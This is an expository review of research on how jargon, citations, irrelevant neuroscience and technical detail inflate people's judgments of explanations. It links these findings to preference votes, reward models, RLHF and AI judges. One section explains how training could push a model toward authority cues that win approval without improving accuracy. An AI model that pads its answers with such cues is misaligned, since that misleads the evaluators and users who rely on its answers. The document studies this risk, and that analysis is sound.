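# Jargon, Citations and Technical Detail as False Signals of Answer Quality

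## How people judge answers they cannot check

People often have to judge answers on subjects they do not know, as jurors do when a toxicologist testifies, or chatbot users do when two replies disagree about a drug. Because they cannot check the content, they rely partly on signs of expertise, such as technical terms, references and detailed mechanisms. These signs tend to accompany knowledge, but a writer can also add them to a wrong answer, and a language model can produce them very easily. Social psychologists have studied this kind of judgment for decades. It now affects AI too, because developers train language models partly on people's opinions of which answer is better.

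In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) used a mock trial to examine whether technical language affects how much laypeople trust an expert witness. Volunteers watched a videotaped case in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. A lawyer asks the worker's expert witness whether other studies have measured the effect of PCBs on animals. In one version, the witness answers that a scientist named McConnell summarized the evidence in 1980, and that PCBs caused liver disease in rats, mice, monkeys and humans, liver cancer in the rats and mice, and diseases of the immune system. In the other version, McConnell was "publishing in the Elsevier Biomedical Press", the rats and mice had "tumor induction", and the remaining findings were "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy in both spleen and thymus". Four graduate students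 in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed equivalent information.

In a pilot test, twenty people rated the technical version of a witness's testimony as much more complex than the plain version (6.92 against 3.41 on a ten-point scale) but about equally persuasive (6.83 against 6.57), and they found the witness no more credible. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but the result is a reason not to assume that jargon automatically impresses people.

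### When a cue is worth trusting

An *evaluator* is a person or model that scores or compares answers. An *authority cue* is a feature, such as jargon, a formula, a citation or a technical detail, that suggests expertise or evidence and that a writer can add without improving the answer. These features can also improve an answer, as when a citation points to a real study that supports the claim. A reader who opens the study is checking content, but the same citation acts as a cue when a reader thinks better of the answer just because they see a name and a year.

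Whether a reader is wrong to trust an answer because it has citations depends on how often citations appear in good answers and in bad ones. A cue is *diagnostic*, meaning that it is evidence of quality, when it appears more often in good answers than in bad ones. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain in much the same way why people defer to experts: experts tend to be correct, and people learn this association and apply it to the next expert they meet.

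An illustration with invented numbers makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that citations appear on 60% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Out of 200 answers, 60 correct ones and 30 incorrect ones then have citations, so a cited answer is correct with probability 2/3. Of the 110 answers without citations 40 are correct, about 36%. Bayes' rule gives the first figure directly:

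$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cited}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that 60% of correct answers have citations but only 30% of incorrect ones do. An evaluator who knows nothing about the subject can then rationally raise her odds that an answer is correct from even to two to one when she sees citations. Citations also help her compare answers. If she is given one correct and one incorrect answer, picks the cited one when only one has citations, and otherwise tosses a coin, she will be right 65% of the time, assuming that citations appear in the two answers independently.

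If every answer carries citations, a cited answer is correct with probability 50%, the same as the evaluator's starting estimate. The answers are as accurate as before, but citations no longer help her tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If she has not noticed the change, she will still put the odds that a cited answer is correct at two to one, when they are now even. If citations instead stayed on 60% of correct answers and rose to 90% of incorrect ones, a cited answer would be correct only 40% of the time, and she would do better to prefer an answer without citations.

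AI judges are language models that a researcher prompts to score or compare answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges that compare answers to questions about images, and finds that they tend to prefer the more informative answer. In the original test set, that answer was misleading in 32% of cases, so an evaluator who always chose it without looking at the image would have scored 68%. The judges scored above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the set so that the more informative answer was misleading half the time, the judges fell to slightly above chance. A score above 65% on the original set is therefore weak evidence that a judge looked at the image. Informativeness is a broader property than jargon or citation, but a judge that favoured either of those could score well in the same way if they usually accompanied the better answer.

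In some settings, technical vocabulary is not a sign of better judgment. *Diptych* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps music producers compare recordings. People who had noted plain impressions before using it wrote longer, more technical judgments afterward, about stereo width, transients and compression, but expert support for those judgments did not rise to match.

### Judging by content and judging by surface

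Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) traced most of the persuasion research of their day to two theories, both of which separate judging a message by its content from judging it by surface cues. Petty and Cacioppo set out the first in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). On their *central route*, a person thinks carefully about the arguments; on the *peripheral route*, the person relies on something simpler, such as the speaker's expertise. The second, the heuristic-systematic model, grew out of Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). Her *systematic* processing takes effort, while *heuristic* processing applies rules of thumb like "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength".

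Petty and Cacioppo's sixth postulate is that as a person's motivation or ability to assess the arguments falls, cues have relatively more influence on their judgment. Ability depends partly on prior knowledge of the topic and how comprehensible the message is. Someone who badly wants to be right but lacks the ability "may be forced to rely on simple cues such as source credibility". This description fits a layperson judging a technical answer fairly well.

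Chaiken and Ledgerwood add a stopping rule: people try to reach the confidence they want in a judgment with the least effort. They use easy cues first, and think carefully only if they are still not confident enough and are capable of doing so. On this account, a row of references could do harm beyond its direct influence on a reader's judgment, by making her so confident that she doesn't open any of them.

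The early experiments support part of this. Chaiken had students read an interview with a university administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates, and who then gave either two or six arguments for his position. Students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments and not to how likable he was. Students who expected to discuss something else responded to his likability and not to the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman pointed out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981) that a reader can count arguments without thinking about them, so the number of arguments may be just another cue. Technical detail can likewise be either something readers evaluate or just a cue. They therefore fixed the number of arguments at eight and varied the quality. The 145 students in their experiment heard a proposal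 for compulsory final exams, to start either the next year or in ten years, and attributed either to a Carnegie commission under a Princeton professor or to a high-school class. Argument quality mattered more when the exams would affect the students themselves. The source's expertise made a significant difference only when the exams would not affect them, though that interaction was barely significant.

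Even this design does not fully separate sound content from content that looks sound. The strong arguments were those that had prompted favourable thoughts in students during a pretest, and they used statistics and data, while the weak ones used quotations and anecdotes.

A larger gap is that both experiments varied how much people cared. A patient reading about her own illness cares a great deal and may still be unable to check what she reads. The mock trial comes closer to her situation. In the main experiment, with 54 mock jurors, Cooper and colleagues varied the witness's credentials as well as his language. When he spoke plainly, jurors went by what he said and his credentials had little impact. When he spoke technically, they found him more persuasive if he had the more impressive credentials. The jargon had an indirect effect, making the content harder to judge so that jurors relied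 on his credentials instead. Each condition had only 12 to 16 people, so the result needs support from other studies. Ratneshwar and Chaiken had provided some in 1991, when they found that people relied on a source's apparent expertise if a message was hard to follow. Cooper and colleagues did complain that some earlier studies had made messages more complex than anything a court would hear, in one case by shuffling the sentences.

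The two theories differ over whether cues and content can work together. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that the elaboration likelihood model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. That seems slightly unfair, since Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum and their fifth postulate allows for biased thinking about arguments. A 1994 experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood recount shows how cues and content can interact. Participants read about a new answering machine in a text that came from either *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine, or a Kmart promotional pamphlet. Among those who believed their opinion would count, clearly strong or weak arguments overrode a source that pointed the other way. When the arguments were an ambiguous mixture, the source influenced what these participants thought about the product as they read, even though they were reading carefully. Many technical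 answers probably look just as ambiguous to a non-expert.

Caring did help people tell a good cue from a poor one. In a 1998 study by Darke and colleagues, also in Chaiken and Ledgerwood's review, students learned that 80% of their peers favoured or opposed a new exam policy, according to a poll of either ten or a thousand people. Students whom the policy would affect gave the larger poll more weight, while the others followed the majority whatever the size of the poll.

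Asking people what they base their judgments on is a poor substitute for such experiments. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 96% of participants agreed that they had judged posts by content, 79% by writing style, 61% by formatting and 50% by links. These answers suggest that people are aware of using both content and surface features. But the answers cannot show how much each influenced their judgments, because a rule of thumb can sway people without their noticing.

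Most of the cues in the classic experiments were attributes of the speaker, such as a title, an institution or a pleasant manner, whereas authority cues, such as Latin terms and references, are part of the text. It is reasonable to guess that these influence readers as a professor's title does, but psychologists have had to test this separately, for instance by adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations.

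### From votes to training

The judgments of non-experts now help shape the answers. A *preference vote* is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. Developers collect large numbers of these votes from paid annotators and the public. Voters need not know the subject, and often see only the two texts.

Votes cost time and money, so developers train a second model to predict them. This *reward model* takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual link between those numbers and the votes, the Bradley–Terry model:

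$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(W(Q,R_1) - W(Q,R_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that people prefer answer $R_1$ to answer $R_2$ for question $Q$. $W$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for $R_1$ gives about 73%. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If voters favour answers with citations, a reward model that scores citations highly predicts votes well, regardless of what the cited sources contain.

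*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a reward model used in their place, rate highly. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The 60% and 30% in the illustration above were fixed, but RLHF can change them. Because a citation raises the score of an incorrect answer too, training could in principle erode the difference that made citations informative.

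An *AI judge* does a similar job without special training on votes. A researcher prompts an ordinary language model to score or compare answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reproduces one such prompt for answers to scientific questions. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert in synthesizing scientific literature, and instructs it to weigh "relevance, accuracy, clarity, and appropriate use of citations" and reply only "A" or "B". The template has slots for the question and the two answers, but not for the cited papers. A judge working from this prompt alone is closer to the mock juror's position than the word "expert" suggests, because it can see that a citation is there and looks apt, but must rely on what it learned in training for anything more.

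### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single cue, such as jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues paired two answers to a question about what regular exercise does for health. One was "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight"; in the other, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". If evaluators prefer the second, jargon is the likely reason. To build many such pairs, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer with more jargon, then rewrite the result in plain words. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any general effects of rewriting would apply to both. The method is good but doesn't isolate jargon perfectly. The jargon version of the exercise answer also includes the breakdown of fat in fat cells, a mechanism missing from the plain version, and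 a reader might fairly give it credit for that.

Votes on real AI answers show how much a cue influences people when they ask their own questions and read as carefully as they choose. But the effect of any one cue is confounded with others. Answers with more citations may also be longer or come from better models, so a correlation between citations and wins combines the effects of all three. Statistical controls adjust only for the differences that were measured.

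Field records, such as court rulings on false citations, show who relied on the citation, who caught it and what happened as a result. They are a poor guide to how often false citations occur, because a false citation that nobody catches leaves no record.

Training studies measure how a model's answers change when researchers train it on human or automated approval. The researchers compare answers from before and after training to see whether jargon, citations and technical detail become more common, and whether accuracy also rises. Votes on existing answers cannot show this, because a reward model's slight preference for jargon might have little effect in training or might make the model use jargon habitually. How far a result applies to other models depends on the reward and on how strongly the researchers optimized for it.

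## Experiments that add irrelevant neuroscience to explanations

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested whether people find an explanation of human behaviour more satisfying when it mentions the brain, even if the mention explains nothing. They took 18 findings from psychology and wrote four explanations for each. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Both kinds came in a plain version and a version with neuroscience that had no bearing on the logic. People rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to +3.

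One of the 18 findings is the "curse of knowledge". In the original research, people read facts that about half the population knows and estimated how many others would know them. Those who knew a fact guessed too high. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might put the figure at 80%. According to the good explanation, people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. According to the bad explanation, people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. The versions with neuroscience began "Brain scans indicate that this 'curse' happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry", and added that this circuitry is involved in self-knowledge. Even if that is true, it only locates the mistake in the brain and doesn't explain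 why people make it.

In the first experiment, 81 novices rated both good and bad explanations, and each novice saw either only plain ones or only ones with neuroscience. The researchers added the same neuroscience to good and bad explanations, so in this experiment it was not diagnostic of quality. Good explanations averaged 0.86 without neuroscience and 0.90 with it, while bad ones rose from −0.73 to 0.16. Novices still preferred the good explanations when all of them included neuroscience, but by 0.74 points instead of 1.59. The rise in an explanation's ratings when someone adds logically irrelevant neuroscience, or other reductive detail, is called the *seductive allure effect*. Reductive detail describes a thing in terms of its smaller parts or more basic processes.

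A further 22 participants, all students in a cognitive neuroscience class, rated explanations at the start and end of the course, and the irrelevant neuroscience swayed them both times. But the 48 neuroscience experts did not rate bad explanations higher when irrelevant neuroscience was added, and their average rating of good ones fell from 0.41 to −0.22.

### Small samples, length and jargon

These groups are small, and experts differ from novices in more than their knowledge of the brain. For example, they are usually older and have more practice at finding fault with research. Many psychologists were also ready to believe the result. In *Critiquing a Classic*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic wrote about the allure of something "which confirms what we already thought we knew".

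Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the comparison of bad explanations with and without neuroscience in five experiments, with 797 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Ratings were higher with neuroscience every time, by between 0.16 and 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five experiments. Pooling these results with the original gave an estimated increase of 0.40 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). The effect therefore replicated, but the original increase of 0.89 points was about twice the pooled estimate.

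Length could also have caused the effect, because the versions with neuroscience in the 2008 materials were always longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations even when the extra words add nothing. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with the same materials and found the same effect. They also added irrelevant social psychology to the plain explanations, and this did not raise the ratings. But readers may have marked those explanations down because the added text was so obviously irrelevant, which would have hidden any benefit from length.

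Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effect of neuroscience from that of length by testing a short and a long version of every explanation. They used four of the 18 findings and more than 300 people. Explanations with neuroscience had an average rating of 0.34, compared with 0.11 for those without it. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. The two effects were independent, and both were smaller than the effect of explanation quality, since real explanations were rated 0.71 points higher than circular ones. The original result included an extra boost for bad explanations, but the best-fitting statistical model in this study did not.

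Weisberg and colleagues also showed people a good and a bad explanation of the same finding and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People picked the good explanation on 63.5% of trials when neither mentioned the brain and on 72.0% when both did, so neuroscience on both sides did not stop them from telling good explanations from bad ones. When only the bad explanation mentioned the brain, the figure was 51.7%, about 12 percentage points lower than with no neuroscience. The researchers describe people as seduced into choosing the bad explanation, which slightly overstates the result, since some of those who didn't pick the good one called the two equal. Undergraduates accounted for most of the drop. Among Mechanical Turk workers, pairs in which only the bad explanation mentioned the brain did not differ significantly from pairs without neuroscience.

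Participants also had to justify their choices in writing. In 84% of the justifications that mentioned the brain, participants counted it in an explanation's favour. One person thought an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Some undergraduates saw the problem, and one wrote "I am interested in WHY the phenomenon occurs". Many participants named an authority cue as their reason for a particular choice, whereas the LinkedIn readers reported after the fact what they generally go by.

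A third experiment tested whether technical terms mattered or any mention of the brain would do. One set of explanations referred only to "brain scans" and a "visual area", while another used terms like "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both sets averaged 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience. Apparently, any mention of the brain was enough to raise the average. However, the data for explanations without neuroscience came from the earlier experiment on length, so the researchers randomly assigned people only to the simple or technical wording. The result agrees with the pilot of the mock trial by Cooper and colleagues, where Latin terms did not make a witness more persuasive. Meaningless mathematics, though, does seem to impress people.

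### Whether the added detail is really irrelevant

Readers may have had a sensible reason to value the neuroscience. In *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) acknowledge the criticism that such information "may have genuinely improved these explanations in some way", although experts had judged that it explained nothing. The 2015 experiments offer some support for this criticism. On one item, neuroscience placed in a separate sentence had little or no effect, and several people complained that it had no connection with the finding. It seemed to have more effect when the wording made the brain a cause, as in a claim that the parietal lobe "governed the babies' expectations". It is reasonable to give an explanation credit for naming a cause, even if that cause turns out to explain nothing.

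In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether irrelevant details from other sciences influence people's judgments of explanations as neuroscience does. They put six fields in order, from physics at the bottom through chemistry, biology, neuroscience and psychology to social science at the top. For four findings from each field, they wrote good and bad explanations, with and without a detail from the field below. (For physics, the detail was about smaller particles or more fundamental forces.) The versions of an explanation never differed by more than four words in length. They told the 259 people in the final sample that the findings were solid and that only the explanations varied in quality.

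Reductive explanations received an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for the others. The effect was clearest in psychology, where the added detail was neuroscience, and only marginally significant in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, explanations that borrowed from psychology averaged lower (0.90) than those that did not (1.13). The same people rated neuroscience as more rigorous, difficult and prestigious than physics, so neuroscience may be persuasive partly because of its reputation.

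An item about lizards shows how hard it is to write detail that is truly irrelevant. Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they also bob them when only another male is near. The good explanation is that males defend their territory and that bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one is that males want mates and often bob their heads in the mating season. The reductive versions of both add that aggressive behaviour goes with raised testosterone. In the bad explanation, this sentence is the only mention of aggression, which is the right answer, so a reader who preferred the reductive version was arguably responding to relevant information.

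In their 2018 study, Weisberg and colleagues avoided this difficulty by not showing explanations. They gave 82 people a series of findings and asked which research methods would help to explain them, from analysing atomic structure to analysing statistics about whole societies. People mostly chose methods from the field itself or the field just below it. The researchers concluded that people understand fairly accurately how the sciences fit together, with some extra attraction to neuroscience. If so, the seductive allure effect looks like a reasonable habit applied in an unusual setting. Scientists often explain a thing by its parts, so reductive detail usually indicates that an explanation contains a mechanism, but the experimenters who tested the effect deliberately removed the mechanism.

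The effect may not be reliable outside psychology. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments, committing to a plan before collecting data. They used materials similar, and in some cases identical, to those in the original research on reductive detail, but could not reproduce the effect. They suggest that it is weaker than previously thought and may be changing over time. Their failure to reproduce it is not very surprising, since the original results for four of the six sciences were marginal.

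### Brain images

A more famous claim is that brain images make research seem more credible. McCabe and Castel (2008) found this in *Seeing Is Believing*, when they gave undergraduates summaries of brain research with a brain image, a bar chart or no illustration. One invented summary argued that watching television could improve mathematical skill, because both activities involve the temporal lobe. The bar chart showed only the lobe's total activity, while the brain image showed that the active areas had a similar shape and position during both activities. Activity in the same areas would strengthen the argument, so the image gave readers some evidence that the chart left out.

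McCabe and Castel found their largest effect in another experiment, which used a BBC News article about detecting criminals with brain scans. People rated their agreement that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector from 1 to 4, and those who saw a brain image beside the article rated it 0.26 points higher. Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this result but had trouble reproducing it. They eventually ran ten replications, some on paper and some online, with 1,971 undergraduates, high-school students and members of the public. Half of the replications used a version of the article in which experts criticize the claim, because the original effect had been larger with that version.

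The pooled estimate, including McCabe and Castel's data, was 0.07 points (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). The individual replications ranged from −0.06 to 0.32, a spread that chance could plausibly produce. One replication with 68 people was statistically significant, and would have looked like a confirmation if it had been the only one.

Growing public scepticism about neuroscience could have explained why the brain image had little effect, so Michael and colleagues ran their five experiments with text to check. The text still had an effect, which makes scepticism an unlikely reason. More likely, the picture added little because the article already described brain research in words. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that brain images added little to explanations that already contained irrelevant neuroscience. Michael and colleagues also asked different questions in the two sets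 of experiments. They asked how satisfying an explanation was when testing text, and whether people agreed with a conclusion when testing the image.

### The size of the effect

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants, all laypeople. It included studies of text, images and mock juries. The overall effect, measured as Hedges' *g*, was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. Hedges' *g* is the average rating with neuroscience minus the average rating without it, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings and adjusted slightly for small samples.

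One way to picture this number is to draw one rating at random from each condition and ask how often the rating with neuroscience is higher. If ratings follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both conditions, the probability is

$$P(\text{with} > \text{without}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. No effect would give 50%, and 0.25 gives 57%. The table applies the formula to Bennett and McLaughlin's main estimates. The last four rows leave out eight outlying experiments.

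| Experiments | *g* | Rating with neuroscience is higher |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Without eight outliers | 0.20 | 56% |
| People saw material with and without neuroscience | 0.28 | 58% |
| People saw only one kind | 0.18 | 55% |
| Only one kind, judged for satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 | 58% |
| Only one kind, judged for convincingness or agreement | 0.09 | 53% |

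The size of the effect varied a lot. Bennett and McLaughlin attribute 87% of the variability in results to real differences between experiments and the rest to sampling error. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new experiment would probably fall, was −0.22 to 0.72, so neuroscience might lower ratings in some settings. Without the outliers, the interval was 0.00 to 0.40. However, they had no prior reason to drop those experiments, and some of the largest effects came from the 2008 materials.

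Publication bias may have inflated the average. The sample contains fewer small experiments with no effect than expected, and only one of the four unpublished studies the researchers found had a significant result. But the shortage of small experiments with no effect might have another cause, since most of the smallest experiments measured satisfaction, where the effect tends to be larger.

Irrelevant neuroscience has a stronger effect when people can compare versions with and without it. In a 2013 experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation if people had already seen a version without one, but had no effect if they saw the version with the image first. Preference votes also involve comparison, so the larger effect is probably the better guide to them. Bennett and McLaughlin expected this difference and also correctly predicted that text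 would have a larger effect than images.

The comparison between satisfaction and convincingness was unplanned, and was made only after the data had been seen. The difference may also partly reflect a difference between text and images, because 11 of the 18 results on convincingness come from McCabe and Castel's article experiment and its ten replications, which tested images. The other seven effects were also small, between −0.08 and 0.12, which makes the finding more believable. On this evidence, irrelevant neuroscience makes people feel that an explanation is good, and that they have understood it, more than it makes them accept its claims. It is therefore more likely to sway evaluators when they are asked which answer is better than when they are asked which is true.

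In several mock-jury experiments, neuroscience evidence made jurors less likely to recommend the death penalty, but it often left verdicts and prison terms unchanged. Evidence of brain damage can make a defendant seem both less blameworthy, which favors a lighter sentence, and more dangerous, which favors a harsher one. Brain damage may also be relevant to the case, so a juror who takes it into account has not necessarily been misled.

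Prior opinions can easily outweigh neuroscience. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had 150 Americans read about an invented study that scanned violent offenders' brains after they watched a video of an execution or of solitary confinement. Depending on the version, the scans supported or counted against the claim that the death penalty deters crime. Supporters of the death penalty rated the neuroscience more highly when it showed deterrence, and opponents rated it more highly when it didn't. An experiment about abortion, with 149 other people, found the same pattern. In both experiments, readers rated the same method differently depending on whether its conclusion matched their opinion. Neither experiment had a version without neuroscience, so they cannot show whether brain scans persuaded anyone more than other evidence would have.

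### A classroom experiment and an online replication

Julia Fischer, a primatologist at Göttingen, has used the curse-of-knowledge item in a lecture on good scientific practice since 2008. Biology and biochemistry students each rate one of the four explanations from −2 to +2. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports the ratings of 887 students up to 2022.

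The students' ratings resembled those of the experts in the 2008 study rather than the novices, although the students were only in their second or third year. They rated the good explanation about 0.55 points lower when it included neuroscience, and gave the bad explanation similarly low ratings with or without it. (The paper gives two inconsistent sets of averages, but both show this pattern.) The result comes from a single item, and a lecture on good scientific practice may make students more critical. Averages also varied considerably from year to year, and the pattern settled only after about 400 students had taken part, whereas the 2008 study had 151 participants across its three groups.

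The classroom results prompted Väth and colleagues to run a preregistered online study in German and English, using all 18 findings. They hoped for 1,000 participants and analysed ratings from 430, most of whom rated four explanations, one of each type. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, but the researchers found no sign that it raised ratings of bad explanations more than those of good ones. That difference had been the most striking part of the original result, and it did not appear in the 2015 experiment on length either.

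Average ratings differed about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment that uses only one or four findings could get quite different results depending on which it uses. For the curse of knowledge, online participants with a similar education to the students gave ratings in the same order as the classroom had. Väth and colleagues had also put the neuroscience in a separate sentence to keep the wording of the explanation constant. If the 2015 experiments are a guide, that may have made it easier to see that the neuroscience was irrelevant, and so made the effect smaller.

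### Novices and experts

Knowledge of the field is the only personal characteristic that consistently predicts who resists irrelevant neuroscience. Bennett and McLaughlin found no reliable difference by age, general education, or enjoyment of effortful thinking. Scores on tests of reflective reasoning did not predict resistance either. In terms of Petty and Cacioppo's theory, laypeople here seem to lack ability more than motivation. Someone who likes to think hard but does not know what a frontal lobe does has little basis for judging the explanation.

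The protection that expertise gives is also narrow. In a 2015 study that Bennett and McLaughlin review, adding neuroscience to a description of a personality test did not sway experts in hiring, but scientists from unrelated fields showed the usual effect. A little knowledge doesn't seem to help either. The students in the 2008 neuroscience class were more attracted to the irrelevant information than the novices were. Weisberg and colleagues suspect that an introductory course may make things worse by teaching students that the brain matters before they can tell when it is relevant.

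The online study by Väth and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of how the effect changes with expertise. Its statistical model places people on a scale from 0, for no high-school diploma, to 5, for a postdoc, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field. A good explanation raises the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.70 compared with a circular one. For someone with only a high-school diploma, the model implies that adding irrelevant neuroscience also raises them by 0.70. The increase falls to about 0.09 for someone with a degree in the natural sciences, and at the top of the scale the added neuroscience lowers the log-odds by about 0.53. These figures assume that the effect changes by the same amount at every step, and the groups at both ends were small, with 37 people at the bottom and 51 at the top.

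The experts in this study were better at ignoring neuroscience than at spotting a circular explanation. They were not significantly better than laypeople at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some people with years in academia rated an explanation that only repeated the finding 2 or 3 out of 3.

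## Experiments with jargon, formulas and difficult words

Irrelevant neuroscience usually makes an explanation more satisfying, but the effects of technical language in general are mixed. Cognitive psychologists have often found that people prefer explanations with jargon, while researchers in science communication have often found that jargon makes a text harder to follow. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, noticed that the psychologists mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were, while the communication researchers mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. They varied all these factors in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people from Prolific, an online panel.

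### Circular and complete explanations

One of the questions was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation only restated this: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". One jargon version kept the plain words and added that "charged leptons collide" (leptons are a family of particles that includes electrons). Another replaced the plain words with jargon and was about as long as the original: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". In the complete explanation, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy, and whatever absorbs this energy can give it off again as visible light.

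Separate experiments, each with more than 730 people, tested circular, partial and complete explanations. Each person read and rated three explanations on different topics: one plain, one with added jargon and one with jargon in place of plain words. Ratings ran from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was for each jargon version than for the plain version.

| Explanation | Jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
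|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Circular | Replaced plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Partial | Added | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.60 |
| Partial | Replaced plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Added | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Complete | Replaced plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Jargon raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular. When jargon replaced plain words in circular explanations, the same people found them more satisfying but harder to understand, so much of the apparent conflict between the two literatures comes from asking participants different questions. The jargon and plain versions had similar word counts, so length cannot explain the difference in ratings.

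Adding jargon raised the average score of circular explanations from about 2.8 to about 3.5, still below the average of about 4.4 for complete explanations without jargon. These figures come from different groups of people, but they suggest that adding jargon to every explanation would roughly halve the advantage of complete ones.

In several of these experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true, so a higher rating does not mean that readers accepted what they read. Cruz and Lombrozo think this inclination to consult experts is arguably good, since laypeople are rarely equipped to decide alone.

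### The gap-filling account

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice something missing from a circular explanation and assume that the jargon supplies it. For example, a reader who is told that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing how bladder cells replicate may well wonder how they do that. If the explanation adds "specifically, changing base excision repair", she can suppose that this is how, without knowing that base excision repair is one of the ways a cell mends its DNA. A complete explanation has no such gap, so the same term only makes it harder to read.

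To test this, they asked 1,014 people how satisfying each explanation was and how many gaps it had. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points but barely changed satisfaction with complete ones (−0.04). People also saw fewer gaps in explanations with jargon, especially circular ones. Cruz and Lombrozo estimated that, for circular explanations, 0.48 points of the rise in satisfaction were associated with the lower gap ratings and 0.37 points were not. This kind of analysis is fairly weak evidence about causes. People answered both questions on the same page, and some may have reported fewer gaps because they liked the explanation.

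Readers could instead be more satisfied because jargon makes the writer seem like an expert. Jargon did make the writer seem more expert, but it did so for complete explanations too, and those became no more satisfying. Seeming expert is therefore not enough to raise satisfaction, though it may contribute, since jargon increased the writer's apparent expertise more when the explanation was circular.

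A reader might also learn something from the jargon. To rule this out, Cruz and Lombrozo rearranged the letters of the technical terms, so that food waste in landfills underwent "dryholysis and egenacidosis" instead of hydrolysis and acidogenesis. The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying and less full of gaps when they contained these words. The effect appeared again when 1,012 people read explanations laid out as social media posts, in which "base excision repair" became "bensatonicity", which removed the informative word "repair".

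Invented words raised satisfaction less than real terms did, by about 0.4 points in one experiment and 0.3 in the other, against 0.80. The comparison is rough because the participants and some of the procedure differed. But it suggests that real jargon has some extra effect, either because people half-recognise it or because it gives them a little information. "Base excision repair", for example, at least indicates that the candles interfere with some kind of repair.

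The partial explanations are harder to reconcile with the account. One stated that burning scented candles "can cause a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" that end in uncontrolled cell replication. This leaves out nearly everything a curious reader would want to know, yet adding jargon did not make it more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo did not ask readers about gaps in that experiment. The vague phrase may have already persuaded readers that there was a mechanism, since they rated the partial explanations without jargon at about 3.9, much closer to the complete explanations than to the circular ones. If so, the effect of jargon depends on whether readers notice a gap.

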